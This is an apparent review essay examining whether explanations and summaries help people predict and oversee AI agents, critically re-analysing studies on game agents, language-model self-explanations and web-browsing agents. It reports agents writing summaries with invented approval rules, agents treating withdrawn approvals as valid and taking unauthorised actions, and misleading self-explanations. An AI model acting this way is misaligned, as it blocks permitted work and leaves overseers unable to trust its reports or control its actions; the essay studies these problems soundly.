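According to the abstract, people guessed better with experiential explanations than with "other standard types of explanation", but the difference was statistically significant only in the comparison with no explanation. Each group had about 20 people. With experiential explanations, 18 of 21 people got both layouts right, compared with 14 of 21 with the average Q-values.

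The experiment also doesn't show that the contrast between routes helped people. The experiential explanation included which shapes were dangerous, whereas people given the other two had to work this out from numbers or colours. A plain sentence such as "the agent avoids blue squares" might have worked as well. Alabdulkarim and colleagues' combined influence models agreed with the agent's action 72% of the time, rising to 83% where at least one influence was fairly strong. Explanations from these models could therefore mislead people in some states, and testing three simple layouts was unlikely to reveal this. The researchers also applied the method to *Crafter*, but there they checked only how closely the models matched the agent's own estimates.

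### Turning one branch of a decision tree into text

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, use a decision tree trained to imitate the agent. To explain one action, they follow the tree's branches from the top to the predicted action for the current state. A language model then turns that path into an explanation in ordinary sentences.

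Their main example is a search-and-rescue game in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Suppose the engineer moves east. If the questions on the path are about unexplored rooms, the engineer is probably exploring and will pass any rubble it sees. If the questions are about rubble, the engineer is probably on its way to clear some. The engineer may therefore act differently after the same move east. By revealing the strategy behind the present decision, the explanation can help people predict a later one.

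In one study, 29 university students watched the agent and predicted its next action, then read an explanation and predicted again. The new explanations led to significantly more accurate predictions than no explanation. They also did better than a literal translation of the path and explanations that a language model wrote from samples of the agent's behaviour. The size of the benefit is unclear because the paper's main text and appendix assign the results to different comparisons. The odds of a correct prediction with the new explanations were about 4 times as high as with no explanation according to the main text, but about 14 times as high according to the appendix.

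People's accuracy didn't differ significantly between the new explanations and ones written by a human expert. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method performs as well as an expert, but the comparison rests on only 16 cases in which people were right with one kind of explanation and wrong with the other. The reported p-value of 0.455 corresponds to a 10 to 6 split of those cases. A significant result required a split of at least 13 to 3, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

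### Helpful explanations and explanations that feel helpful

Zhang and colleagues also asked people which explanations better helped them understand the agent's next action. People significantly preferred the expert's text to the new explanations, although they predicted about equally well with both. They showed no clear preference for the new explanations over those written from samples of behaviour, although they predicted much better with the new ones.

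In interviews, some participants said that an explanation based on samples didn't fit the agent's strategy, but still liked it as much or more. They reasoned that it could have been right for an agent with a different policy. People also couldn't reliably tell which explanations contained invented facts. Asking users whether an explanation seems right is therefore a poor way to catch errors, even when they can watch the agent.

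In the *StarCraft II* study, people with causal explanations predicted better than people without explanations but didn't rate their own understanding significantly higher. They found the explanations more complete and satisfying than the lists of quantities, but their trust in the agent didn't change significantly. In the *Ms. Pac-Man* experiment by Septon and colleagues, average satisfaction was almost the same with reward bars as with HIGHLIGHTS videos, despite a large difference in accuracy.

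The ratings and the predictions matched more closely in the experiment with dangerous shapes. Of the 21 people with experiential explanations, 17 described them as useful in their comments. Across all the groups, 89% of those who found their explanation useful had predicted both new layouts correctly. But people had already seen the right answers, which may have influenced their opinions, as in the Social Security study.

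### A study with a language model as the reader

AXIS (Agentic eXplanations via Interrogative Simulation) explains decisions by running simulated experiments. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues applied it to simulated driving in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025). When a user asks why a car changed lanes, a language model can remove another car from the simulation or change how one behaves, then check the result. If the first car stays in its lane after a merging car is removed, the model can attribute the lane change to the merging car. The model repeats this process for up to ten rounds before writing its answer.

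Another language model, Claude 3.5, took the place of human participants in the evaluation. It read the explanations and chose the car's goal and next action, each from four options. The evaluation used ten driving scenarios and compared AXIS's explanations with ones that the same language models wrote without a simulator.

| Model writing the explanation | Next action, without AXIS | Next action, with AXIS |
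|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59% | 45% |
| Llama 70B | 27% | 64% |
| o4-mini | 59% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59% | 50% |

Claude predicted the next action correctly 53% of the time without an explanation. The explanations Llama wrote without a simulator seem to have misled Claude badly, and AXIS corrected this. But for three of the five models, accuracy on the next action fell with AXIS. Accuracy on goals rose for four models and stayed the same for the fifth.

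The percentages are consistent with 22 questions per model, so the rise from 59% to 73% would be three more correct answers. The researchers also used the AXIS explanation from whichever round was rated best for preference and correctness, while the simpler method had only one attempt. The results show what Claude could learn from the explanations, and people may learn something different. Gyevnár and colleagues leave a study with people to future work.

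### Which explanations carry over to new states?

An explanation of one decision can help people predict another if it tells them something that is still true in the new state. The clearest case is the experiment with coloured shapes, where a blue square that is dangerous in one layout is dangerous in the next, so people only have to remember one fact. But in Anderson's game, the agent's best target changed with the health and position of every object on the map. People would have had to work out how the agent weighed these against each other, and 14 explained decisions weren't enough for that.

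The *StarCraft II* study tested this directly with eight prediction questions. In four, the agent followed a causal chain that people had already seen, but with different numbers of units or buildings. The other four required people to combine chains from different clips, and they did slightly worse on these. The significance tests cover only the total score, on which the group given causal explanations averaged about 1.2 more correct answers than the video group. Most of that lead could have come from the familiar questions, so the study is good evidence that causal explanations help people predict behaviour in similar states, but weaker evidence that they help in new ones.

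An explanation of one action may not help predict even the next one. Before their human study, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the agent's next action from explanations GPT-4 had written. For an agent that cleared rubble and rescued victims as it found them, explanations based on the path through the decision tree led to correct predictions in 80% of cases when the agent still had some distance to go to its goal. Accuracy fell to 40% when the current action would complete the goal, while explanations based on samples of behaviour gave 75%. The path contained the reasons for the current action, which usually had little to do with what the agent would do after finishing.

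Knowing the agent's strategy wasn't always enough to predict its next move. One agent followed a fixed route, ignoring rubble and victims. GPT-4 identified this strategy 80% of the time when given the decision path, but predicted the next move only 40% of the time. When given samples of the agent's behaviour instead, it predicted 65% of the moves but almost never identified the strategy. Someone trying to predict this agent's moves would probably need both the explanation, to learn that it was ignoring the victims, and a few clips of its route, to see where it would turn.

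## Can people predict language-model agents from explanations of their behaviour?

Most of the agents in the earlier experiments chose from a short list of actions, such as the six in *Unlock*. An agent built on a language model reads a request, writes text or calls a tool such as a web search or a file editor, reads the result, and continues. Its state is all the text it works from, including its instructions, its earlier steps and the results from its tools. Its actions are also text, so nobody can list them all. The agent can also write an explanation of its own behaviour, which the game-playing agents could not.

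It is also hard to tell which states are similar. In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B explained a program containing a function that generates random numbers. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were renamed "a" and "b". Both versions do the same thing, so almost any summary would treat them as one state. The right prediction here is also a frequency, because a language model can respond differently to the same text each time.

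### Counterfactual simulatability

Researchers have mostly studied a simpler problem than predicting what a tool-using agent will do. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested whether an explanation of one of a model's answers lets people predict its answers to related questions. They called this property counterfactual simulatability.

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
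2. A language model writes related questions, called counterfactuals.
3. A reader works out which answer the explanation implies for each one. If it implies none, the researchers drop the question.
4. The model answers the remaining questions, and the researchers compare its answers with the reader's.

Precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the reader was right. Generality measures how varied those questions are, and equals 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of them.

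Suppose a model explains that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly". The related questions are whether penguins, robins and ostriches can fly, and whether eagles eat fish. The explanation implies nothing about fish, so that question isn't counted, and the reader expects the model to answer "yes" to the other three. If the model answers "yes" only for robins, the explanation's precision is ⅓, because only one of the reader's three predictions is right, even though all three of the model's answers are true.

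One measure of similarity divides the number of words that two questions share by the number of different words in both questions combined, ignoring common words such as "can". "Can penguins fly?" and "Can robins fly?" share one word out of three, as do the other pairs, so the generality is 1 − ⅓ = ⅔. A narrower explanation, such as "all eagles can fly", might leave only the questions "Can bald eagles fly?" and "Can golden eagles fly?". These share two words out of four, so the generality would fall to ½, but the precision could well be 1.

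Chen and colleagues had people read explanations of yes/no answers to questions that require several facts. Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. GPT-4, for example, said a bacon sandwich was hard to find in Casablanca because Moroccans don't commonly eat pork, but then said pork belly was not hard to find there. Precision barely correlated with how plausible people found an explanation (0.02 at most), which is further evidence against relying on ratings.

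These scores have no baseline. Guessing would be right half the time, and readers could probably do better from their own knowledge of the subject. The scores also leave out the roughly 40% of generated questions for which the explanation implied no answer. But the explanations clearly affected what readers expected. When the researchers made each model defend an answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83% to 38%.

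### Open-ended answers

A reader may be able to predict some of what a long answer will contain, though predicting its exact wording is nearly impossible. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) split each explanation into points and measured how many held for the model's next answer. For example, if GPT-4 Turbo explained that a news summary should include the key event, people checked whether its summary of another article included that article's key event.

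Precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries and 0.51 to 0.59 for medical suggestions. The news result may be less impressive than it looks, because most people would expect a news summary to include the key event without reading an explanation. The medical result is less certain. GPT-4 Turbo also split the explanations into points, and human annotators judged that it did this correctly only 57% of the time for medical suggestions, compared with 96% for news. Only 52 of the 90 medical counterfactuals were usable.

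### Explanations from newer models

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added the missing baseline, which is the accuracy of predictions made without the explanation. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, mostly on judgements about short profiles, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other language models then predicted the tested model's answer for a profile that differed in one or two details, with and without its explanation. The score was the gain in accuracy from the explanation, as a share of the largest gain possible.

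The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which was 11% to 37% of the possible gain. However, in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model being predicted, all five reader models predicted wrongly after seeing the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

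Mayne and colleagues emphasise that a model's own explanations helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. The difference was consistent but small. In the GPT-5 family, for example, the models' own explanations gave 35.9% of the possible gain and other models' explanations gave 31.7%. Across the five families, other models' explanations gave about 90% of the benefit of the models' own, so readers seem to gain mostly from any sensible explanation of the answer and only a little from information the model has about itself.

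Karvonen and colleagues looked at behaviour that is harder to explain. Their program searches conversations, most of them with real users, for unexpected responses, then edits the prompts to find out what caused them. In the main test, Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and estimated whether an edit would change the response. Three tools for interpreting the model's internal activity did not improve Opus's predictions. They did not help GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either.

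The researchers also trained models to write explanations of their own behaviour. These explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits, but misled stronger ones with specific claims that were often wrong. A patient profile lists everything that could have affected the answer, so an explanation only has to pick out the details that mattered. In a long conversation, the cause may be an easily overlooked detail, such as the name of a parameter. But Karvonen's program looks for surprising responses, so its cases are probably harder to predict than typical ones.

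### Whether models cite the factors that matter

Someone supervising an agent might use the reasons it gives for a decision to predict what would change that decision. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, tested whether such reasons were accurate enough to support these predictions. They had language models make two kinds of decision that could form part of an agent's work: choosing one of 13 financial advisors for a client, and rating how risky a prompt is. Each model also named the three factors that had influenced it most.

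The researchers then measured each factor's influence in two ways. A factor's necessity score is how often the decision changes when only that factor changes. For example, if changing a client's age leads to a different advisor in two out of three trials, age has a necessity score of 0.67. A factor's sufficiency score is how often the decision stays the same when that factor is kept but the other changeable information is removed.

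| | Choosing an advisor | Rating a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between stated order and necessity | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Correlation between stated order and sufficiency | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Answers that left out a factor with a higher necessity score | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| Answers that left out a factor with a higher sufficiency score | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The last two rows count answers in which a factor the model omitted scored higher than the weakest one it named. The test is demanding for the choice of advisor, because the model had to find the top three of 18 factors, and a random choice would almost always fail unless many scores were tied. Each score also came from only three trials, so some omitted factors probably scored higher by luck. The stated reasons are therefore informative, but a supervisor who assumed that nothing else mattered would often be wrong.

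More reasoning helped models choose which factors to name. When GPT-5.4 chose an advisor without reasoning, it left out a factor with a higher sufficiency score in 76% of answers, compared with 40% at its highest reasoning setting. Its ranking of the factors improved less steadily. Pawar and colleagues did not test whether people could use any of these explanations.

### People gained less than models did

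In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested 28 volunteers, who read a yes/no question and GPT-4's answer to it, then predicted GPT-4's answer to a related question. The volunteers predicted first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

With explanations, people's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The gain in accuracy is about 15 more correct answers out of 700, which could easily be due to chance. Accuracy did not improve on two of the seven kinds of related question, and fell slightly on one of them, although Hong and Roth write that explanations "consistently" improved it. The large rise in confidence is more worrying, because people were still wrong more than a third of the time.

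The volunteers' comments suggest why the explanations helped only sometimes. People did well when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the new question. But one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer wrongly inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this as an example of a persuasive detail leading someone to abandon a correct answer.

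### Can a language model stand in for the human reader?

Testing people is slow and expensive, so researchers often use language models as readers instead, as Mayne and colleagues did, and Gyevnár and colleagues for AXIS. Whether this is reasonable depends on the reader's task. Two of the studies used Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, to compare models with people. If two readers agree on 75% of yes/no questions when they would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.5.

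| Task | Agreement between people | Agreement between people and GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring answers to factual questions (Chen) | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Inferring which of two responses a model prefers (Chen) | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Checking news summaries (Limpijankit) | 0.35 to 0.71 | 0.48 to 0.71 |
| Checking medical suggestions (Limpijankit) | 0.73 to 0.76 | 0.54 to 0.74 |

On three of the four tasks, the model agreed with human readers about as well as people agreed with each other. The choice of model matters, because GPT-3.5 had a kappa of only 0.34 on the factual questions and 0.06 on the preferred responses. But these tasks had strict rules. Chen's readers had to decide what an explanation logically implied, and Limpijankit's had to check whether a point appeared in a text.

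Hong and Roth gave people more freedom in how they made predictions, and found much lower agreement. Their model matched people's predictions 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, this would be a kappa of about 0.2. People also disagreed with one another, which probably explains some of the disagreement with the model.

The models also gained far more from explanations than people did. Averaged over all conditions, accuracy rose by about 30 points for the weaker of the two reader models, 15 for the stronger one and 2 for people. The comparison is imperfect because people saw only GPT-4's explanations, while the models' averages cover explanations by three models. Even so, the gap is large enough to cast doubt on using language models to estimate how much an explanation would help people. The gains of 4 to 11 points that Mayne and colleagues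 measured could be smaller for human readers, or absent.

Language models are better suited to screening out poor explanations before a human study. If a capable model can't work out what an explanation implies, people may struggle too. A model's success is weaker evidence that people will succeed, because they may miss a clue the model used or trust their own idea of the answer instead.

### From single answers to sequences of actions

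All the prediction tests above concern single responses, including Karvonen's, although about 9% of the conversations in the main source were records of agents at work. Pawar's measurements also concern single decisions. None of these studies tested whether people can predict a series of actions by an agent using tools.

The results may not carry over to longer tasks. In Mayne's tests, the more capable models typically gave misleading explanations 7% of the time. If an agent with that error rate explained each of 20 decisions and the errors were independent, there would be a 77% chance that at least one explanation was misleading. A wrong prediction can also lead to more wrong predictions. If someone expects an agent to edit a file and it deletes the file instead, they will predict the next few steps as if the file still existed.

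Some features of an agent's behaviour on a long task could be easier to predict than a single answer. For example, someone may know that an agent always tests its code before it finishes, but not know which commands it will use. Researchers could therefore ask people to predict events, such as whether the agent will ask for permission, and run the agent many times from the same point to measure how often each event happens.

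### Summaries that agents write for themselves

Agents already summarise long tasks for their own use. A language model can process only a limited amount of text, so some programs use a process called compaction, in which the agent summarises its work so far, deletes most of the record, and continues from the summary. Unlike a policy summary, this summary covers only one task, but it often includes what the agent may do next, and anyone monitoring the agent could read it.

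*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) studied how often such summaries contain permissions or requirements that the record contradicts. The agents worked on invented tasks, such as correcting customer records or publishing reports, and a separate list defined what they were allowed to do. In a set of new tasks, two AI readers found unsupported restrictions in 1.2% of summaries by Qwen3-8B and 2.4% of those by gpt-oss-20b, two small models whose weights are public. They found unsupported authorisations in 0.1% of the Qwen3-8B summaries and 1.3% of the gpt-oss-20b summaries.

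The true rates may be higher, because the AI readers saw only summaries that a simple program had already flagged. Chu labelled 60 items and agreed with the AI readers on 78% (kappa 0.38). Chu and another human reader both found unsupported claims more often than the AI readers did, which is another reason to check AI readers against people.

To test whether the unsupported sentences affected later actions, Chu restored each task to the moment of compaction and ran the next stage eight times, four with the original summary and four with those sentences replaced by neutral text.

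| Unsupported claim | What the agent did later | Original summary | Edited summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction (main planned test) | Asked for confirmation | 126 of 148 runs | 119 of 148 runs |
| Authorisation (two sets combined) | Took an unauthorised action | 24 of 120 runs | 7 of 120 runs |
| Authorisation (later set) | Took an unauthorised action | 17 of 48 runs | 11 of 48 runs |

The planned test of restrictions found no significant effect (p = 0.58), although a follow-up found a weak one (p = 0.027). During development, the same edit had reduced requests for confirmation from 98% of runs to 59%. The most common false restrictions at that stage tended to be rules the agent had invented, such as that it needed approval to publish on an internal wiki. In the later tests, most seemed to come from a real request that the system had rejected for naming the wrong target.

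The evidence on false authorisations is more suggestive, but Chu decided to combine the first two sets only after seeing the results. Many of the false authorisations described a withdrawn approval as still valid, or a casual comment as an approval. In one case, someone had approved a change of name and withdrawn the approval two steps later. The agent went ahead in two of four runs with the original summary and in none with the edited one.

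The results also show that a false statement in a summary can be useful for prediction. Someone who read an unsupported restriction in the planned test and expected the agent to ask for confirmation would have been right in 85% of runs. But they might have been wrong about why, since the agent still asked in 80% of runs without that sentence. False authorisations are less useful for prediction, because even with the original summaries the agents took unauthorised actions in only 20% of runs in the combined sets. Chu did not have people make these predictions.

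Changing one sentence in the agents' instructions prevented many of the false restrictions. Chu replaced "Some actions need approval." with a sentence explaining where requirements come from, and the share of summaries with unsupported restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3% in new tasks. The agents still asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before.

### Agents' reports about responsibility

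People might also try to predict what an agent will do from its account of its own part in a joint result. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) studied these accounts in a game that 764 people had played in an earlier experiment. Two players each choose how far to go in search of food. Going further brings larger rewards but a greater risk from a predator. The average of their choices determines the result, and each player then divides the credit or blame between the two players. The researchers ran 400 pairs of agents, all based on Llama 3.3 70B, with instructions that made some more cautious than others.

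Like people, the agents moved towards their partners' choices and claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures. People who gave more weight to their partner's results showed less of this bias (a correlation of −0.25). The correlation was weaker among agents (−0.15) and almost disappeared (−0.04) after the researchers controlled for how far apart the partners were. Okada and colleagues conclude that the agents' judgements of responsibility were largely unrelated to their willingness to compromise, and warn against relying on such reports for oversight.

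Agents' reports did reflect what had just happened. Agents took more responsibility when they had made the riskier choice, and this effect was about as strong as it was in people. The finding therefore does not show that agents' reports are unrelated to their behaviour. The correlation among people was also weak, and a supervisor could not have predicted much from it. The study used one model, and the instructions about risk may have made its behaviour more rigid.

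*TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found other systematic mismatches between what agents said, believed and did, in strategy games where players have incomplete information. At each move, the researchers recorded the agent's reasons and its beliefs about its opponents, and checked both against the state of the game. Such records could help researchers find the moves where an agent's explanation is most likely to mislead a reader.

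## Does predicting an agent better make people better at overseeing it?

A correct prediction helps an overseer only if it leads to a better decision. Most kinds of decision overseers make don't depend on knowing the agent's next move.

### What overseers have to predict

| Decision | What the overseer has to predict |
|---|---|
| Deploy the agent | How often and how badly it will fail in the situations it will meet, including ones nobody has tested |
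| Choose between two agents | Where the two will behave differently, and which differences matter |
| Limit the agent's scope | Which kinds of situation or action lead to serious failures |
| Intervene | What the agent is about to do, and whether a person could do better in the time left |
| Stop the agent | Whether its errors will continue, and what it will leave half done |

Someone approving a delivery robot for a hospital needs to know how often it will block a corridor or hit somebody, not whether it will turn left at the next corner. Someone limiting its use may only need to know that it drives badly on wet floors. Deciding when to stop an agent can require more detailed knowledge. If it has deleted the old version of a file but not yet saved the new one, stopping it may do more harm than letting it finish.

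Predicting an agent's actions corresponds to only one part of oversight, the decision to intervene, and provides only part of what a person needs to know for that decision. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, a 2026 study of people supervising a robot, novices waited for clear signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping. Experienced operators gave it more time and stepped in when it was navigating inefficiently. One of them had correctly noticed the inefficiency, but thought only afterwards that the robot would probably have corrected itself.

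People using the critical-states method of Huang and colleagues only have to remember which dangerous situations they saw the policy handle, and take control in any others. This requires less of them than predicting the policy's actions.

Overseers can also put off a decision while they find out more. In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about using AI recommendations, and listed 60 actions that people would take in response to 12 kinds of information. These included calling a pharmacist and talking to another teacher. To take these actions, a person has to recognise that they don't know enough, which is different from being able to predict the system.

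### A more accurate reader can be a worse overseer

Suppose an agent passes through 1,000 states. It acts safely in 990 of them, but in the other 10 it will cause harm unless a person intervenes. Overseers intervene whenever they expect harm. Readers of summary A correctly predict what the agent will do in 95% of the safe states and 20% of the dangerous ones. Readers of summary B do so in 85% of the safe states and 80% of the dangerous ones. A missed danger does 100 units of harm, a needless intervention does 1, and a justified intervention does none.

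| | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 94.25% | 84.95% |
| Needless interventions | 49.5 | 148.5 |
| Missed dangers | 8 | 2 |
| Total cost | 849.5 | 348.5 |

Readers of Summary A make more accurate predictions, but their decisions cost more than twice as much. An overseer who never expected harm would have the highest accuracy, 99%, and a cost of 1,000.

Which summary is better depends on how bad it is to miss a danger. If c is the loss from each missed danger, the total loss is 49.5 + 8c with A and 148.5 + 2c with B, so A is better when c is below 16.5. That might be true for a film recommender, but it probably isn't for a system that can delete a company's records.

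Even with summary B, about 95% of interventions are needless because dangerous states are so rare, and people who are usually wrong may stop intervening. If B's readers ignored half of their suspicions at random, they would miss six dangers and the cost would rise to about 674. That is still below A's cost, but it removes most of B's advantage. A study that asks people to predict but not to act on their predictions can't measure this effect.

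### Valuing an explanation by the decisions it improves

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes measuring explanations by their effect on a specified decision. The researcher must state the available actions, the possible states of the world, and how good or bad each action would be in each state. The researcher then compares people with an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each kind of situation leads to each outcome and always chooses the action with the best expected result.

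It uses three quantities:

- The best achievable gain is R_X − R_∅. R_X is the ideal decision-maker's expected result when they can see all the features of each case, and R_∅ is their result when they can see none.
- The gain that people have not already made is R_X − R_H. R_H is the ideal decision-maker's result when they see only what people decided without the explanation.
- The actual gain is the average result of people with the explanation minus that of people without it, measured in an experiment.

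Guo and colleagues call these the theoretic, human-complementary and behavioural values of an explanation.

In the example with 1,000 states, an overseer who couldn't see the state would do best to intervene every time, for a loss of 990. If the visible features always revealed which states were dangerous, an ideal overseer would have a loss of 0, so the largest possible improvement is 990.

Now suppose that people without a summary correctly predict 90% of ordinary states and 40% of dangerous ones. They make 99 needless interventions and miss six dangers, for a total loss of 699. An ideal decision-maker who saw only these people's choices could do no better than follow them, so the largest possible gain is 699. Summary B reduces the loss to 348.5, an actual gain of 350.5, or about half of what was possible. Summary A raises people's accuracy from 89.5% to 94.25% but makes them worse overseers,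 with an actual gain of −150.5.

The first two quantities don't depend on the summary, so a researcher can estimate them before testing an explanation and choose another task if people already achieve nearly all the possible gain. But the estimates require data on which cases turned out to be dangerous, and there may be hardly any for a new agent that rarely fails.

Guo and colleagues designed the method for explanations of individual predictions, and applying it to policy summaries takes some care. A policy summary is the same in every state, so by itself it can't tell an overseer which states are dangerous. It can only help people interpret what they see. The ideal decision-maker doesn't need that help because they already know how the situation relates to the outcome. The ideal decision-maker's result is a ceiling for human overseers, not a prediction of what anyone could learn from five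 clips.

Guo and colleagues re-analysed two earlier human studies and found much more room for improvement in one than in the other. In the first, people were poor at spotting fake hotel reviews without help. Heatmaps marking important words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, similar examples by 8, and heatmaps marking random words by 7, so part of the benefit may have had little to do with what the explanations contained. In the second, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations offered little that people's own judgements didn't already include, and they changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points.

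A third demonstration was closer to approving a model for release. A language model, Qwen3-14B, stood in for human judges and used a model's internal features to decide whether that model had been trained on toxic comments. The explanations improved Qwen's accuracy by at most 4 points. The three most important features contained nearly all the useful information, so Qwen evidently failed to use much of it.

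### When a prediction test misses a difference in oversight

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a prediction task can identify which explanation will lead to better decisions. It compares two kinds of explanation on a prediction task and a decision task. A simulated AI judged from photographs of meals whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients, and was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed four similar meals for which the AI had the fat content, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

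In the prediction task, 183 people saw an explanation and a meal's true fat content, then predicted the AI's answer. In the decision task, 65 other people saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation and gave their own answer.

| Correct answers | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Own decision, when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Own decision, when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

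People predicted the AI equally well whether the explanation used similar meals or ingredients, but they caught its errors significantly more often with the similar meals. The prediction task alone would not have shown this difference, which mattered most for oversight. People's preferences were also misleading. Most preferred the similar meals in the prediction task, but in the decision task most preferred the ingredients, even though they caught fewer errors with them.

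Buçinca and colleagues suspect this happened because a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, while someone making a decision can skip it. An interview study offers some support. Its 11 participants did the decision task while thinking aloud, and their preferences resembled those from the prediction task, perhaps because talking made them pay more attention to the explanations. The same could happen with a policy summary. Participants in an experiment read it carefully because they expect questions, but a supervisor halfway through a shift may not look at it.

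In the experiment, people with explanations got 74% of their own decisions right, about the same as if they had always accepted the AI's answer, because the correct recommendations they rejected offset the errors they caught. The experiment concerned separate judgements about photographs, so it doesn't show how well prediction tests work for agents. It also doesn't show that good predictions are useless.

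### Working beside an agent whose rules are on the screen

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) tested prediction and teamwork with the same agent. A person and a programmed teammate built a house in *Minecraft*. The teammate could collect materials and craft some items, but only the person could build. Its policy consisted of two decision trees with only four endpoints each, one to infer what the person was doing and one to choose its own action.

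The teammate came with either no explanation, a short phrase giving its policy's current output, or the trees with the active path highlighted. The trees were the policy, so they represented it exactly.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display. Every two minutes the researchers paused the game, blanked the screen and asked questions. Some questions were about the teammate's next action, or what it would do if the situation were different. People answered these significantly better with the trees than with no explanation. Both kinds of explanation improved their understanding of how the teammate made its current decisions.

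In the second experiment, 30 people with at least 20 hours' experience of *Minecraft* built the house themselves, and the researchers measured how long each team took. The 13 slower players finished significantly sooner with the short phrase than with the trees or no explanation. The trees gave them no benefit. The 17 faster players took significantly longer with an explanation than without one, and longer still with both trees instead of one.

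The display that improved prediction didn't improve teamwork for either group. Paleja and colleagues think the fast players lost more time attending to the explanation than they saved by understanding their teammate better. The researchers had tuned the teammate to be cooperative, so experienced players could probably guess most of what it would do. The result might differ with a teammate that behaved surprisingly or made dangerous mistakes.

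The experiments measured prediction and teamwork separately, so they can't show whether the people who predicted best also worked best. The researchers also divided the players into two groups after noticing two clusters in their building times, which makes the difference between the groups less certain than a planned comparison would. But reading an explanation during a task may hinder people in other settings too. Studying the trees beforehand could avoid this problem, though this experiment didn't test that.

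### Finding a faulty agent

Before release, an overseer has more time to study an explanation. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) tested this kind of oversight by asking people without AI expertise to identify which of two agents playing *Space Invaders* was flawed, with and without explanations. This is a more realistic test than predicting a move, but participants knew that one agent was flawed. An inspector usually has to decide whether there is a fault at all, and may see only one agent.

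*ASQ-IT* (2023) compared ASQ-IT, the tool for requesting clips, with HIGHLIGHTS. The study simulated faults by pairing a simple driving agent with one that preferred the top lane or one that tried to hit other cars. Participants ruled out explanations of the fault, formed their own hypotheses and checked them. Eight people used ASQ-IT and five watched HIGHLIGHTS clips, so the study could detect only a very large difference in performance.

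*ACTER* (2024) tested whether explanations could teach people how to prevent an agent's failures. Each explanation identified an earlier action the agent could have changed to avoid a crash and gave a better alternative. A comparison group was told only which action to change. Both groups then saw new crashes without explanations and tried to work out how to prevent them. They identified the right action in 42.59% and 42.22% of cases, although the group that had seen the alternatives was significantly more confident. Since both groups had explanations, the result shows only that adding the alternatives did not improve accuracy.

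### Supervising agents that use computers

In newer studies, people supervise language-model agents that browse the web or write software. The agents usually provide a record of their steps, which summarizes one task rather than a policy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people can use such records to catch errors. Each study had 12 participants and used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and lets people edit its plan, approve actions or take over.

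In the first study, participants gave the agent three set tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Of the 12 completed attempts, 10 had the wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one. Only three people noticed the estimate, and none of them got the correct answer. Participants found the full record of steps long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result.

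The second study compared three shorter summaries of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A written summary linked its claims to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that the family would bring no guests. Participants recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the written summary and 65% with the specification.

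These percentages correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgements, and each kind of summary was tested on different tasks, so the ranking is tentative. The researchers made the summaries by hand, and summaries made by a program might contain errors. The participants' written explanations are more informative than the ranking. People who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can correctly show that the agent visited the right website and compared prices, but omit that it read the wrong price. Policy graphs could encourage the same mistake, because a sensible overall strategy doesn't guarantee that each step goes well.

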